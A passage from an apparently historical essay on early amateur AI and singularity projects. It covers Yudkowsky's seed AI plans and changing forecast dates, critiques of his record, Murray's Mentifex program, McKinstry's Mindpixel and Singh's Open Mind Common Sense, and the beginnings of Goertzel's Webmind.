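Yudkowsky planned to have volunteers write a basic AI architecture called Aicore as open-source software, the way others had built Linux, because he thought a mind was too complex for any single project "with a realistic level of funding". He also wanted a new programming language, Flare. Companies would then use the software for the modest purpose of helping programmers find errors and write programs more cheaply. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because the human brain has no part devoted to code as it has for vision. His model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher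 Douglas Lenat, which had come up with ideas in games and chip design that no person had thought of. He hoped that commercial users would pay for much of the development, and that the final program would run on rented supercomputers and improve itself past human level.

The Singularity Institute was to coordinate all this, fund the prototype and later the seed AI, and take donations from supporters. Yudkowsky expected it to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people, with most of the money eventually coming from Silicon Valley millionaires. He admitted that such a group might not meet the 2005 or 2010 date, but thought it could probably finish the work given unlimited time. He was also prepared for governments to object, and considered moving the project to Australia or even China.

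After Yudkowsky and others founded the Institute in July 2000, he declared much of the plan obsolete. He now thought an AI industry might not be needed. The Institute no longer intended to develop the software as open source, and instead a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in "Coding a Transhuman AI". The old plan would remain a fallback if the problem proved harder than he now thought.

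In a short time, Yudkowsky went from thinking the job needed an industry to thinking it needed a small team, though nobody had built a working system in between that showed it was getting easier. The Institute's documentation for Flare was just as confident, promising solutions to problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Garfinkel, who had not evaluated Flare himself, thought this claim was substantially overconfident, and added that Yudkowsky's technical work of the period had not been of much clear use to later AI developers.

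### What he said, and when

Yudkowsky made his most striking claim, which named no year, in the same September 1998 message in which he gave up the sum as a scenario. He said that with as much computing power as a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he thought he could build an AI of superhuman scientific ability within five years. The singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. With much less computing power, which a large share of the existing internet could supply, it would take about ten years. He concluded that humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996". He wrote that he believed in the singularity because he personally thought he could bring it about.

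A year later a list member asked where he had got the year 2020. Yudkowsky replied that AI researchers would need that long "to think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have it done by 2005.

| When | What he said | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 essay, in a later version | Hardware matches the brain in 2021; he would like to do it sooner | Forecast, with a wish |
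| September 1998 | Vinge's range, 2005 to 2030, as his own guess | Forecast |
| September 1998 | Five years with a Manhattan Project and brain-scale computing; about ten with much less computing | Conditional claim |
| September 1999 | 2020 if others do it without him | Forecast |
| September 1999 | 2005 | Wish, close to a target |
| *The Plan to Singularity*, 1999 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target |
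| January 2001 | Accepts 2008 when a correspondent puts it to him; range up to 2020 | Forecast, partly a planning date |
| Singularity Institute, 2001 | 2005 to 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Forecast, dependent on funding |
| October 2001 | 2005 to 2020 covers nine-tenths of the probability; up to 2025 without an organised drive | Forecast |
| January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Forecast |

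In 1999 Yudkowsky's forecast was at least ten years later than his target. By 2001 the middle of his forecast had moved to 2008 or 2010, almost exactly his 1999 target. He might have learned something in between that made him more optimistic. But he had also founded an organisation to meet the target, and people who start a project tend to overrate its chances.

List members did not always remember the dates correctly. In January 2002 one member thought Yudkowsky had predicted a sudden takeoff in 2006, and said the archives for January 2001 showed a range of 2008 to 2025. Yudkowsky did not remember the 2006 prediction but took the member's word for it, and gave his current range. The 2008 to 2025 range does not match Yudkowsky's message of 17 January 2001, in which he treated 2025 as far too late.

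### Why the date moved

That message was a reply to Jim Fehlinger, who had read Yudkowsky's web essays and worked out how old he himself would be when the singularity came. As Fehlinger remembered it, the date was first 2035, when he would be 83, then 2025, "a more comfortable target", and now 2008, before he had retired or paid off his mortgage. He asked whether Yudkowsky was counting on better software or a radical change in hardware. Yudkowsky told him not to rely on getting out of the mortgage, since the range still went up to 2020, and gave four reasons for the shift.

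The main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. Earlier he had imagined the whole human race linking its computers to produce the seed AI as the culmination of its programming knowledge. Being able to build it himself would have justified an earlier date, but he had only an untested design, and the difficulty of such a design is very hard to judge, especially for the person who thought of it. Many earlier AI researchers had also been sure of their designs.

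He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second. Yudkowsky argued that the brain must therefore use enormous numbers of them in parallel to do in one step what a fast processor could do in a sequence of steps that each take little computation. He pointed out that a spreadsheet would also need massive parallel power if it ran on a 200-hertz chip.

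The new hardware estimate could account for nearly all of the shift by itself. A cut by a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings of computing power, and a cut by a factor of ten thousand is a little over thirteen. If computing power doubles every two years, the cut brings the date forward by 20 to 27 years. The move to 2008 is 17 years from 2025 and 27 years from 2035.

The estimate may not be right, because it requires that at least 99.9 per cent of the brain's processing be a workaround for slow neurons, and the spreadsheet analogy does not measure that share. Even enough hardware would not produce a mind without the software. Garfinkel notes that huge amounts of computing power and data have been central to recent progress in AI, which also counts against the estimate.

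Yudkowsky's next reason was that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected. Cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of ideas about the singularity had also moved faster, though to a lesser extent. He gave Fehlinger no examples. Faster progress in nanotechnology might have produced better computers, but in his plan it mainly brought the deadline forward, which is no reason to expect the work to finish sooner. The nanotechnology he expected by 2010 did not arrive.

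His last reason was that he had changed the question. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting a pension. Now he asked when he needed to do something if he wanted to do it before the singularity. A person who thinks the singularity could come at any time from 2008 to 2035 might answer the first question with 2035, the date by which it should have happened, and the second with 2008, the earliest it could happen, without having learned anything in between. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yudkowsky also told Fehlinger that 2025 now looked "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. But the sequence 2035, 2025, 2008 makes his opinion seem to have changed more than it did.

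### How the list responded

The Extropians were more sympathetic than almost any other audience, but some of them found Yudkowsky hard to take. In August 2000 he accused a member named Al Billings of calling the singularity "pie-in-the-sky" and told him not to criticise other people's work. Billings asked what work he meant. Yudkowsky answered that he had chosen to spend his entire life on this field, and that the correct response would have been surprise that anyone was working on it. His complaint about manners was fair, but Billings's question was reasonable, because Yudkowsky did not yet have a program to show.

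Two months later, members debated the year 2020 in a thread titled "Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper". One member thought forecasters of the past twenty years had been too optimistic, citing the space colonies and moving sidewalks expected by 2000. Andrew Lias (2000), in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, replied that forecasters err in both directions. Science fiction writers had imagined moon colonies by 2000, but none had foreseen small computers. Lias therefore thought it "rather foolish" to assert that the singularity would happen before any given time. It might happen by 2020, in 2520, or tomorrow if some obscure line of research succeeded.

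Eugene Leitl, who had attacked the four-year sum in 1996, found this too harsh. He wrote that people could surely assign probabilities if they assumed that no war, asteroid or other disaster intervened. His own probability was tiny for the next day, rose quickly to a peak slightly after 2020 and then fell. He would be "genuinely surprised" if the singularity had not happened by 2050. If it hadn't, he wrote, people could telephone him in his home for the elderly or leave a note by the dewar, the flask in which cryonics companies keep frozen bodies.

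Lias then conceded most of the forecast. He said he had chosen 2520 and tomorrow as deliberate extremes and, like Leitl, would be surprised if nothing had happened by 2050. But he objected to giving dates in public. He argued that AI researchers had already embarrassed themselves with confident dates, so outsiders treated the field as a joke. If the Extropians tied their warnings to a year and the year passed, they would look like the evangelicals who keep announcing the date of the rapture, and people would ignore them at a time when it might be critical to listen. He thought even "Sometime in the 21st Century" was risky. He wanted them to say only that a crucial event was approaching and might well happen within their lifetimes.

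Lias was right that failed dates damage a group's reputation, but nobody can show that a prediction was bad if it says only that an event "may well" happen within some unspecified lifetime. A group that followed his advice would protect its credibility but could not find out whether it was deserved. Leitl gave a most likely date and a year by which he would be surprised if the event had not happened, so outsiders can check his prediction even though it admits uncertainty.

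Lias also had an objection unrelated to dates. He thought many on the list assumed a more intelligent being would be more rational, when greater intelligence might just as well bring a greater capacity for irrationality. He therefore considered it naive to trust a superintelligence to do the sensible thing, and said the singularity scared him. Leitl was less worried, reasoning that he could only die once. Lias replied that a truly malevolent machine might do worse than kill him. After a couple of days the thread had drifted to whether a secret American agency already had an advanced AI, as a message of 6 October shows.

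The question of embarrassment came up again in October 2001, when somebody on the list suggested that young people might expect the singularity sooner than older ones. One member in his fifties answered that he expected it sooner than Yudkowsky did. Leitl added that one advantage of predicting 2040 or 2050 was that the forecaster could easily avoid looking foolish, because by then he would be in a home for the elderly or a cryonics dewar. Leitl had made the same joke the year before about his own outer limit of 2050, so he was presumably laughing at himself too.

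Yudkowsky took the point seriously. He did not want to look foolish either, because he might lose support, but he thought that people who could not bear to be publicly wrong ended up planning for 2040 when "2005-2020 covers nine-tenths of the probability spectrum". He would extend this range to 2025 if there were no organised drive towards the singularity. He called a singularity in 2050 "absurd" unless there was a nuclear war or a mass revolt against machines. He ended by saying that he was exposing himself "to the test of fire" and accepted that he might be wrong.

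Leitl's suggestion explains why a person might prefer a late date, but it isn't evidence that late dates are wrong. Forecasters also have reasons to prefer early dates, and a founder who needs money and volunteers has more such reasons than most. Yudkowsky deserved credit for making testable predictions. Both his date ranges have now passed without a singularity, the longer one at the end of 2025.

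### The disavowal and the dispute over his record

On his personal website, Yudkowsky later told readers to regard anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He gave a reason in May 2006 on his own mailing list, SL4. He had only learned in 2003 of psychologists' findings that human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways, and he then "had to throw out all my futurism from previous years and start over". This statement also covers his forecast of January 2002, which the website's cutoff leaves out.

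Yudkowsky explained the conjunction fallacy in a criticism of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Adding a detail to a story can make it sound more plausible, but every added detail makes it less probable. *The Plan to Singularity* is a good example of this problem. If it had depended on five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success given the ones before, the chance of completing all five would have been about 33 per cent. By 2006 he was telling the list that it would be easier to build an AI than to stop people from trying to predict when it would arrive.

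In 2022 Garfinkel brought the old dates back into discussion. By then Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI whose goals conflict with human ones was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel took the danger seriously, and put the risk of such a catastrophe this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. But he thought that many people, especially newcomers to the effective altruism movement, were frightened because they trusted Yudkowsky rather than because they had examined the arguments. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who was clever and had thought about AI risk for a long time.

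Garfinkel presented the early record as two clear failures. Yudkowsky had predicted that nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and by default cause human extinction, and later that his small team would probably build a transhuman AI around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also listed later positions he thought overconfident, such as Yudkowsky's expectation that a few programmers with little computing power might suddenly produce a superintelligence. He admitted that he had picked the examples for being bad, had not fully read some of the documents, and thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would want to correct something. He also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken account of these failures. In Garfinkel's reading, when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he discussed why he had taken so long to worry about AI, not why his forecasts had been wrong.

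The 2006 message partly answers that complaint, because in it Yudkowsky publicly rejected his earlier forecasting and explained what had been wrong with his method, though he did not mention the dates. He returned to them some two decades after making them, in a comic dialogue about a "certain teenaged futurist" who had written in 1999 that the most realistic estimate for a seed AI's breakthrough was 2020. He thought it unfair to hold the futurist to modern standards, because almost nobody in 1999 was putting probability distributions on such things. That excuse is only partly right, since Leitl described a probability distribution on the Extropians list in October 2000, and Yudkowsky himself was talking about nine-tenths of the probability a year later.

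Some of the replies to Garfinkel concerned Yudkowsky's age. One commenter compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay that anyone might have written. Garfinkel had acknowledged that Yudkowsky was only about twenty, but thought the example was still relevant because Yudkowsky had thought hard about the subject and the belief was a large part of the reason for founding the Institute. Garfinkel's argument is better, since people do not usually start an organisation because of a school essay. Others pointed out that the Institute had called its dates only a guess that depended heavily on funding. That is a fair correction to Garfinkel's summary, but it does not apply to the message of October 2001, in which Yudkowsky put 90% of the probability before the end of 2020.

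Richard Ngo, another researcher concerned with AI risk, objected to the whole approach. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but argued that most people have no embarrassing predictions only because they never made any big claims, and that for anyone breaking new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought people should discount Yudkowsky's confidence but still follow the general direction of his views more than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel replied that thinking originally and giving reliable probabilities are different abilities, and that the difference between a 5 per cent and a 99 per cent risk matters a great deal to someone dividing money between AI and other dangers. Ngo thought that few real decisions were that sensitive to one person's number, and another commenter disagreed at length.

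How much the old dates should count also depends on how many separate failures they represent. The table has ten entries, but the forecasts made from 2001 onwards restate one opinion, so they amount to roughly one miss at 90 per cent confidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss one in ten forecasts made at that confidence. The nanotechnology forecast is a more serious problem for Yudkowsky because, like his present view, it predicted that a new technology would soon cause a disaster that most other people did not expect. Two failures are still a small sample, and a biased one because Garfinkel chose them for being failures. He later accepted part of this criticism, writing that he should either have defended his conclusion about deference properly or have offered the examples as "some evidence about the reliability of Yudkowsky's risk estimates".

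## Two hobbyist projects: Mentifex and Mindpixel

While Yudkowsky was still designing his seed AI, two other amateurs had already put projects on the web that the public could try. Arthur T. Murray of Seattle, who called himself Mentifex, a made-up Latin word for "mindmaker", wrote a small program that he said could think. Chris McKinstry, a self-taught Canadian programmer who worked at an observatory in Chile, collected true-or-false statements from the public to use in building a thinking machine. Both men attracted a lot of ridicule. In 2002 the Extropians argued over whether anyone in AI could fairly call such people cranks when the field had no agreed theory of intelligence to judge them by.

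### How Murray's program worked

Murray set out his theory in *Brain-Mind* (1981), a paper for a small Seattle magazine. In his model, each sense feeds its own memory channel, which he compared to a flat ribbon. The ribbon records one "slice" of experience per moment and never alters it afterwards. Threads he called associative tags cross the ribbons at right angles and link whatever happened at the same moment, so the sound of a dog can call up its image. Movements have channels too, which he compared to a piano keyboard because recalling a movement sets off the muscle. A core of abstract concepts above these channels gives an animal roughly the mind of a dog, and human reason needs a further layer of language.

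He invited readers to refute the model but made that difficult. He claimed, for instance, that a person whose memory channels had filled up could still speak several languages but would remember nothing new. He offered no experiment to test this and asked readers to judge it in light of the whole model, so the claim's only support was the theory itself.

According to Mentifex AI's *The AI Mind FAQ*, Murray later wrote the program, first in a scripting language on the Amiga, a home computer. He announced it on Usenet in 1994, when it "first began to think". Users of Forth, a compact programming language, showed interest, so he started a Forth version intended for robots. In 2001 he added a JavaScript version that anyone could run on a web page by clicking a link.

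The program kept a numbered list of concepts, each linked to an English word. When a user typed a sentence, it looked up every word. A familiar word raised its concept's activation, a number for how prominent the concept was at that moment, and an unfamiliar word got a new concept. Activation then spread along the links, or as Murray put it in *MindForth Free AI Source Code for Robots*, "spikes of excitation flit from concept to concept". To produce a "thought", the program searched for strongly activated concepts, put them in subject-verb-object order, and let the leftover activation fade. For negative sentences, it kept a mark beside the verb, and when it found the mark, it used a sentence pattern containing "not".

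If a user types "robots make tools", the program stores three concepts and the links between them. When the user later types "robots", activation spreads to "make" and on to "tools", and the program can print the sentence back. But if it has also stored "children make noise", activation may pass from "make" to "noise" instead, and the program will print "robots make noise", which no one typed. The program cannot check whether this sentence is true, though a generous observer might call it an original idea.

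Murray found one sympathetic reader in the professional literature, Paul Frenger, who wrote about the Forth program in a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery and returned to it six years later in *Forth and AI revisited* (2004). Frenger found it interesting that the program could understand subject-verb-object sentences, learn new things and connect recent experiences with older memories. This is a fair description of an ingenious hobby project, and Frenger did not claim there that the program was intelligent.

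### The singularity of July 2002

Murray himself claimed much more. On 19 July 2002, in *Announcing AI Singularity* (Mentifex, 2002), he told the Extropians, "We are within the epoch of the AI Singularity now", and said it was just hard to see. He called his program "the germinal seed AI, the Mother of All Singularities", said it had been there for many months, and ended with "Quake, tremble and enjoy!"

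Some of this was showmanship, but he did give evidence. In January, a module called Rejuvenate had made the program "immortal". Murray had suggested in 1981 that a robot could reuse its memory channels by erasing the oldest slices, and the module probably did something similar, which would let the program keep running without filling up its memory. Since June he had been enlarging its built-in knowledge, which was now "36 unique words packed into a 37-word sentence". The night before, he had added modules for negation. Visitors could type "robots make tools" and then "robots do not make people", but they had to introduce the verb "make" in a positive sentence first. He called the result a prototypical reasoning machine.

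Murray typed the 36-word sentence into the program himself, so its length reflects his input rather than the program's ability. The negation modules show a little more, because the program could store both assertions and denials and keep them apart, as any program that reasons in English would have to do. But producing grammatical sentences, even new ones, is easy. A program with only 12 nouns and 6 verbs can print 12 × 6 × 12 = 864 different subject-verb-object sentences, or 1,728 with negation. Nobody will have typed in most of these, and many will be false or silly.

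Better evidence of reasoning would be a conclusion that follows from several stored statements but matches none of them. For example, a program told that robots make hammers and that all hammers are tools should be able to conclude that robots make some tools. Murray's program could not yet do this. When a critic asked him in September 2003 how an intelligent agent reasons abstractly, Murray answered in *Standards in Artificial Intelligence* that reasoning by syllogism was "the next step", if and only if the project got funding.

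Nothing in Murray's announcement was relevant to the singularity either. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to redesign itself, whereas Murray and a few volunteers wrote every improvement to his program by hand. Even if the program had reasoned well, that would not have shown that it could improve itself.

Murray kept announcing the breakthrough. In July 2003 he advertised that AI "has been solved". In the *User Manual of MindForth Artificial Intelligence for Robots*, he wrote that the Forth program became fully intelligent on 22 January 2008, and welcomed the reader to the technological singularity. He explained that the program had previously produced "spurious associations of gibberish", the same kind of fault as "robots make noise". By his own account, then, the program he had announced in 2002 did not think logically. In *Extrapolating First Working AGI MindForth*, Murray (2018) wrote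 that artificial general intelligence had arrived in the program and was "expanding slowly".

In these statements Murray was describing the present, not making forecasts, setting target dates or making conditional claims. Anyone with a web browser could check his description the same day. This was unusual among the amateurs, most of whom put the singularity far enough ahead that readers had to wait to check their predictions.

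### Flyers, links and replies

Murray spent decades looking for readers. The magazine printed about 500 copies of the issue with his 1981 paper, and about 170 went free to people who had written computer articles for *BYTE* magazine. Around 1990 the paper, now titled *Know Thyself* (Murray, 1981), was on discs of free software, with a note asking people to pass it on. He asked website owners to link to his project and to copy one of his diagrams, which he drew in keyboard characters so that they would display correctly in plain text. He also posted to Usenet groups that were not about AI, including one for the programming language C++.

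His best-documented campaign took place in Seattle in August 2001, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main academic meetings. On the first day he handed out several hundred flyers. Murray (2001), in *A.I. in the news*, described the program they advertised as evolving towards "full civil rights on a par with human beings" and a superintelligence beyond any human IQ. The flyers also invited people to discuss AI in coffee shops, under an abbreviation that looked like the conference's. A woman who worked for one of the sponsoring societies apparently took this for a rival conference and told him there was a conflict of interest. She suggested that he talk to the society's executive director, but he went to lunch instead.

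He reported that most people were very receptive, apart from a few "snooty" senior roboticists. That is hard to judge, because he was the only witness and people can accept a leaflet without being interested in it. He also listed seven visits to his website that week from American military addresses, including the Pentagon's, and called this snooping, though he conceded that the visits might have no connection with his flyers. When another Usenet user asked whether there had been any arrests, he replied that his "psy-ops meme-flood" had caused no loss of personal liberty.

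Usenet readers mostly answered Murray with jokes. In July 2003 Aozotorp (2003), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) has been solved*, passed on his advertisement and remarked that it looked like a lot of data just to get somebody to tie his shoe. Murray joined the thread and told readers to throw out all traditional AI textbooks in favour of his own, *AI4U*. He then listed the book's good and bad points. The bad points included that people on the internet considered his project "oddball" and that better and more authoritative textbooks existed. The thread soon turned to acronyms, and one participant offered to define artificial intelligence as anything that behaved completely unlike Arthur T. Murray.

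David B. Held gave a more careful critique in the September 2003 thread. He said that a theory of mind should explain what people already observe and predict something they do not yet know but can then confirm, and he thought Murray's theory did neither. Murray's numbered concepts reminded him of the numbered connections on a server, and he laughed when he saw them. Murray had also treated brain circuits that researchers had spent their lives studying as details to leave to volunteer programmers.

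Held compared Murray's work with ACT-R, a Carnegie Mellon University project that models human thinking on a computer. Its researchers had published many separate models, each of one mental task, because the evidence suggested that the brain was a collection of specialised devices. Murray had one model for everything, and it was too vague for anyone to build. Held concluded that Murray was "a crackpot of the highest order". In a later message, he jokingly praised the emotional stability of a one-line program he had written to print "Hello, world!"

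Murray answered the insults politely and conceded a lot. He agreed that the program was "precariously brittle", but said that someone had to build a brittle mind first and that cleverer people could make it robust. When Held asked whether a machine would have the same feeling as he did on seeing red, Murray replied, "You've got me there." He had no real answer to Held's main point, that the brain is not a blank slate. Instead he listed the programmers who were translating his code into other languages, like Java, Lisp and Python, and wrote that once there were enough of them, "then we scale up". This fit his own standard of success. He wrote in *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Programming* that the test of good AI programming was "viability out on the wild Web", which a program can pass by attracting people who copy it, whether or not it thinks.

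### A mind from a billion answers

In the mid-1990s, McKinstry wrote a program to compete in a contest based on the Turing test, in which a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. He dropped the program after a few months because he thought the test was flawed. His alternative was the Minimum Intelligent Signal Test, which allows only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sky is blue. A machine would count as intelligent if it answered as many of them correctly as a person does.

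The change is useful because it produces a score instead of a judge's impression. A machine that guesses at random will get about half the answers right, and on 10,000 questions its score would rarely be more than one percentage point from 50 per cent. A machine that scored 55 per cent would clearly be doing better than guessing, and its makers could see whether the next year's version was better. But the questions have to be new to the machine, because a program that looked up 10,000 stored answers would get a perfect score without any intelligence.

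McKinstry then moved from the test to a method for building the machine. According to *Like Minds* (Kushner 2008), the fullest account of his career, McKinstry announced an "Internet Wide Effort to Create an Artificial Consciousness" on comp.ai in July 1996. People across the web would supply simple statements, each true or false, and he would use them to train a neural network until it imitated a human mind. Doug Lenat, the author of Eurisko, had been building a database of common sense called Cyc since 1984, but using trained staff and a special programming language made the work slow and expensive. McKinstry wanted volunteers to write the statements in plain English.

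McKinstry relaunched the project in July 2000 as Mindpixel. A mindpixel was a single statement, named by analogy with the pixels that make up a picture on a screen. The business plan suited the dotcom boom, with contributors receiving 20 shares in his company for every statement. They also checked each other's statements for accuracy. McKinstry estimated that roughly a billion mindpixels would combine into a working digital brain, which he called GAC, for Generic Artificial Consciousness. When a reporter asked what it might be worth, he said it was "like inventing teleportation".

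He does not seem to have promised it by any particular year. Kushner writes that McKinstry was certain his database would become a thinking machine in the near future, but gives no date. In August 2002, McKinstry posted the summary of a forthcoming book chapter in *Re: Millionth Mindpixel Created Today!* (McKinstry, 2002), writing that his method could lead to a robot that would "ultimately" pass the Turing test. Neither man used the word "singularity" there. McKinstry did tell friends that he would upload his mind into a machine and never die, a hope that many Extropians shared, but he was predicting a humanlike machine, not the runaway improvement that Good or Yudkowsky had in mind. His figure of a billion is best read as a conditional claim that a mind would result if enough people contributed.

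Mindpixel fell far short of the billion statements McKinstry thought he needed. It took almost 26 months to collect its first million, and at that rate a billion would have taken more than 2,000 years. The final total was about 1.5 million, or 0.15 per cent of a billion, so nobody ever tested whether a billion would have worked.

The plan was weaker on how the statements would become a mind. One Usenet critic told McKinstry in 2002 that he still had no clue how to do anything useful with his "collection of factoids". But the summary McKinstry posted in reply did describe a method. A computer would generate many small programs, score each one by how well it told true statements from false ones, keep and recombine the best, and repeat. The surviving programs would represent meanings as positions in a many-dimensional space, and would have to classify statements they had not seen before, which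 meets the objection about looking up answers. He also thought this space would explain why people can hold about seven items in short-term memory.

Robert French argued in 1990 that no machine could pass a rigorous Turing test unless it had lived a human life in a human body, because some answers depend unconsciously on the whole of a person's experience. McKinstry replied that a large enough collection of statements could stand in for that experience. Early results on whether small collections already helped would have been more useful than the estimate of a billion statements, but he reported none in the summary.

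### The same idea at MIT

In September 2000, two months after McKinstry launched Mindpixel, Push Singh, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), announced a very similar project called Open Mind Common Sense. He set it up with David Stork, a researcher from Stanford, to collect factual sentences from the public, such as "every person is younger than their mother". Singh, a student of Marvin Minsky, had argued in a widely read 1996 paper, "Why AI Failed", that the hard problems of AI all required common sense and that nobody could avoid this by working on them one at a time. Bill Gates sent him an encouraging note about the paper.

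Singh's public announcement was nearly as bold as McKinstry's. He wrote that he was trying to build "a computer with the basic intelligence of a person", and he once suggested to a fellow student that computers with common sense could solve all the world's problems, including starvation in Africa. The Usenet group where he posted was no kinder to him than to McKinstry. Jorn Barger, one of McKinstry's regular opponents, asked how the new project was "any less moronic than Mindpixel", and another poster called AI researchers con artists.

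Singh defended his rival McKinstry, calling Mindpixel "courageous", but in the same message he criticised him for running the project as a company and handing out shares that would never have any value. He preferred his own website, and McKinstry agreed. Singh also dismissed the plan to train a neural network on the database as "clearly ridiculous". McKinstry answered that Open Mind could not keep out rubbish because its contributors did not check each other's statements, and he proposed a bet on whose database would achieve intelligence first. Both men died in early 2006, when neither database was close to intelligence.

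Open Mind collected more than 700,000 statements in just over five years, fewer than half as many as Mindpixel. But Singh published papers with Minsky, MIT offered him a professorship, and by 2008 a Honda research institute in California was using his data to give its robots some common sense. McKinstry had found no commercial partner, and he complained privately that Open Mind got all the attention because of MIT's name.

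He had a point, but the name was not the only difference. Singh let others use his collection freely and did not claim that it would become conscious once it was big enough. When McKinstry sent him a paper on statistical models of language in July 2002, Singh answered that such methods were "still too weak to learn complex things" and that large databases helped, but the right way of learning from them was missing. Stork thought that nobody would contribute if they were "making some guy in Chile rich", but McKinstry, the man he meant, received more statements.

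Singh was right about the methods of 2002, but in hindsight his "clearly ridiculous" looks too dismissive. Neural networks now easily answer everyday questions like McKinstry's, though they learned from ordinary human writing, and from far more text than he ever had. If an average mindpixel was eight words long, his whole collection came to about 12 million words, or some 120 novels. Minsky seems to have recognized early how much data this would take. By McKinstry's account, Minsky told him in the mid-1990s that a network could learn to be something like a person from true-or-false statements, but that the collection "would have to be enormous".

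Usenet users treated McKinstry more roughly than they treated Murray. He had posted there for years about his theories and his personal life, and he answered abuse with abuse and sometimes with legal threats. In December 1996 his opponents set up a newsgroup solely to make fun of him. Many of them scoffed when he said he had moved to Chile to work on the world's largest telescope, but he then produced evidence that he had.

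Journalists were friendlier, mainly because of the shares. Foresight Institute's *Mindpixel project will apply psych test to AI model*, a short item from an organisation that promoted nanotechnology, repeated the project's figure of nearly 40,000 members in more than 200 countries and described its plan to give GAC a standard psychological test for adults. The psychologist Robert Epstein, who was to supervise the test, was more cautious than the project and said that nobody knew whether a normal personality could be built out of "millions of little pieces". Epstein also invited McKinstry to write the book chapter, which finally appeared in 2008, and told Kushner that the concept was "as good as many others". When the Usenet critic called the technical press gullible, McKinstry agreed up to a point, but thought that peer review was a different matter.

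### Who counts as a crank?

On 19 February 2002 Eugene Leitl forwarded a magazine column, *Hermits and Cranks* (Shermer, 2002), to the Extropians list. The column looked back at a 1952 book in which the mathematics writer Martin Gardner explained how to recognise a scientific crank. Gardner thought the most important sign was that cranks work in almost total isolation from their colleagues. He said they also believe themselves to be unjustly persecuted geniuses, regard their colleagues as blockheads, attack the greatest scientists and the best-established theories, and write in jargon they have often made up.

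Yudkowsky answered about two hours later that he was not sure anyone in AI could legitimately count as a crank. He argued that a physics crackpot contradicts established experiments and well-confirmed theories. In AI, the researchers who thought they had a general theory of intelligence all disagreed with each other, and the rest lamented that the field had none. An amateur's theory might be stupid, wrong or a rehash of ideas from the 1960s, but people with doctorates were still rehashing those ideas. He thought McKinstry's GAC was "probably the worst AI theory in human history", but he said nothing in established theory ruled out that enough yes-or-no questions would produce general intelligence. The only person he would confidently call an AI crackpot was Mentifex.

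His description of the field was reasonable. A year later Minsky himself complained that AI had lost its way, and a participant in the thread about Murray's book asked what Minsky's own approach had to show for fifty years of hard work. Gardner had also left room for debatable theories that lack sufficient data, between those that are almost certainly true and those that are almost certainly false. His example in 1952 was the expanding universe, which scientists have since confirmed. Yudkowsky was in effect saying that every theory of general intelligence was still debatable in this sense.

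But Gardner's signs concern how people behave, so readers can notice them without an established theory. They don't sort the amateurs very well, however. Murray, McKinstry and Yudkowsky all coined their own terms and worked mostly outside peer review. Murray doesn't fit the description of a crank in some respects, since he admitted faults in his program and conceded that there were better textbooks than his, though in the same message he told readers to throw out the traditional ones. In his 1999 remark about AI researchers and the cardboard box, Yudkowsky came rather close to calling them blockheads. As a self-taught theorist, he also had a stake in the question.

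The weakness in his argument is that a field can compare results even without a theory. Held asked Murray for either a confirmable prediction or a program at least as intelligent as other current projects, and a critic could apply either test without knowing what intelligence is. Singh didn't need a general theory to say what Mindpixel lacked, because he knew what the learning methods of the day could do. Nor does an idea deserve much of anyone's time just because nobody can refute it, since the same would be true of an unlimited number of bad theories.

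The argument holds for McKinstry's central claim that a billion statements would be enough, since nobody had a billion statements or a theory that could settle the matter without them. Yudkowsky's "who knows?" was fairer to him than "worst in human history". The argument fails for Murray, who claimed to have a thinking machine already. Yudkowsky gave no reason for making Murray the exception, but a good one was that anyone could type a few sentences into Murray's program, which had a 36-word vocabulary, and see without a theory of intelligence that it was not a superintelligence.

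## Ben Goertzel's companies and the ten-year plan

Ben Goertzel, the mathematician who had found academic AI boring, had far more resources than Murray, who had a few volunteers, or McKinstry, who paid his contributors in shares. Goertzel's company, Webmind, had investors, offices on several continents and at one point 130 employees, but it collapsed in 2001. He then worked on two successors to its software with much less money, and argued that smarter-than-human machines could be about ten years away if people made a serious effort to build them.

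### The rise and fall of Webmind

Goertzel (2001) told the story of the company in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, written a week after the company closed. He was frank about his mistakes, but he was also calling potential investors at the time, so his account of the finances is more reliable than his praise of the software.

In late 1996 Goertzel was a research fellow in Perth, Australia. Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, came across his web article on the "global brain", an intelligence he expected to emerge from the world's computer networks. Goertzel thought nobody could build the global brain directly, but a program that read the whole internet, understood much of it and added to it might cause it to emerge. He moved to the United States to build that program. His company began in August 1997 under the name Intelligenesis, with six founders, of whom only Pazer had business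 experience.

Her family provided the first money in early 1998, enough for a few months. A *Wall Street Journal* column then brought in money from wealthy readers, and a friend's loan kept the company going until a small Chicago venture capital firm invested in early 1999. Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the bank UBS, became chief executive that year and invested his own money. Few of these investors understood the software. One of the Chicago partners used to call Webmind the best "cocktail party investment" his listeners would ever see, because if it failed they could at least say they had been in on an interesting swindle.

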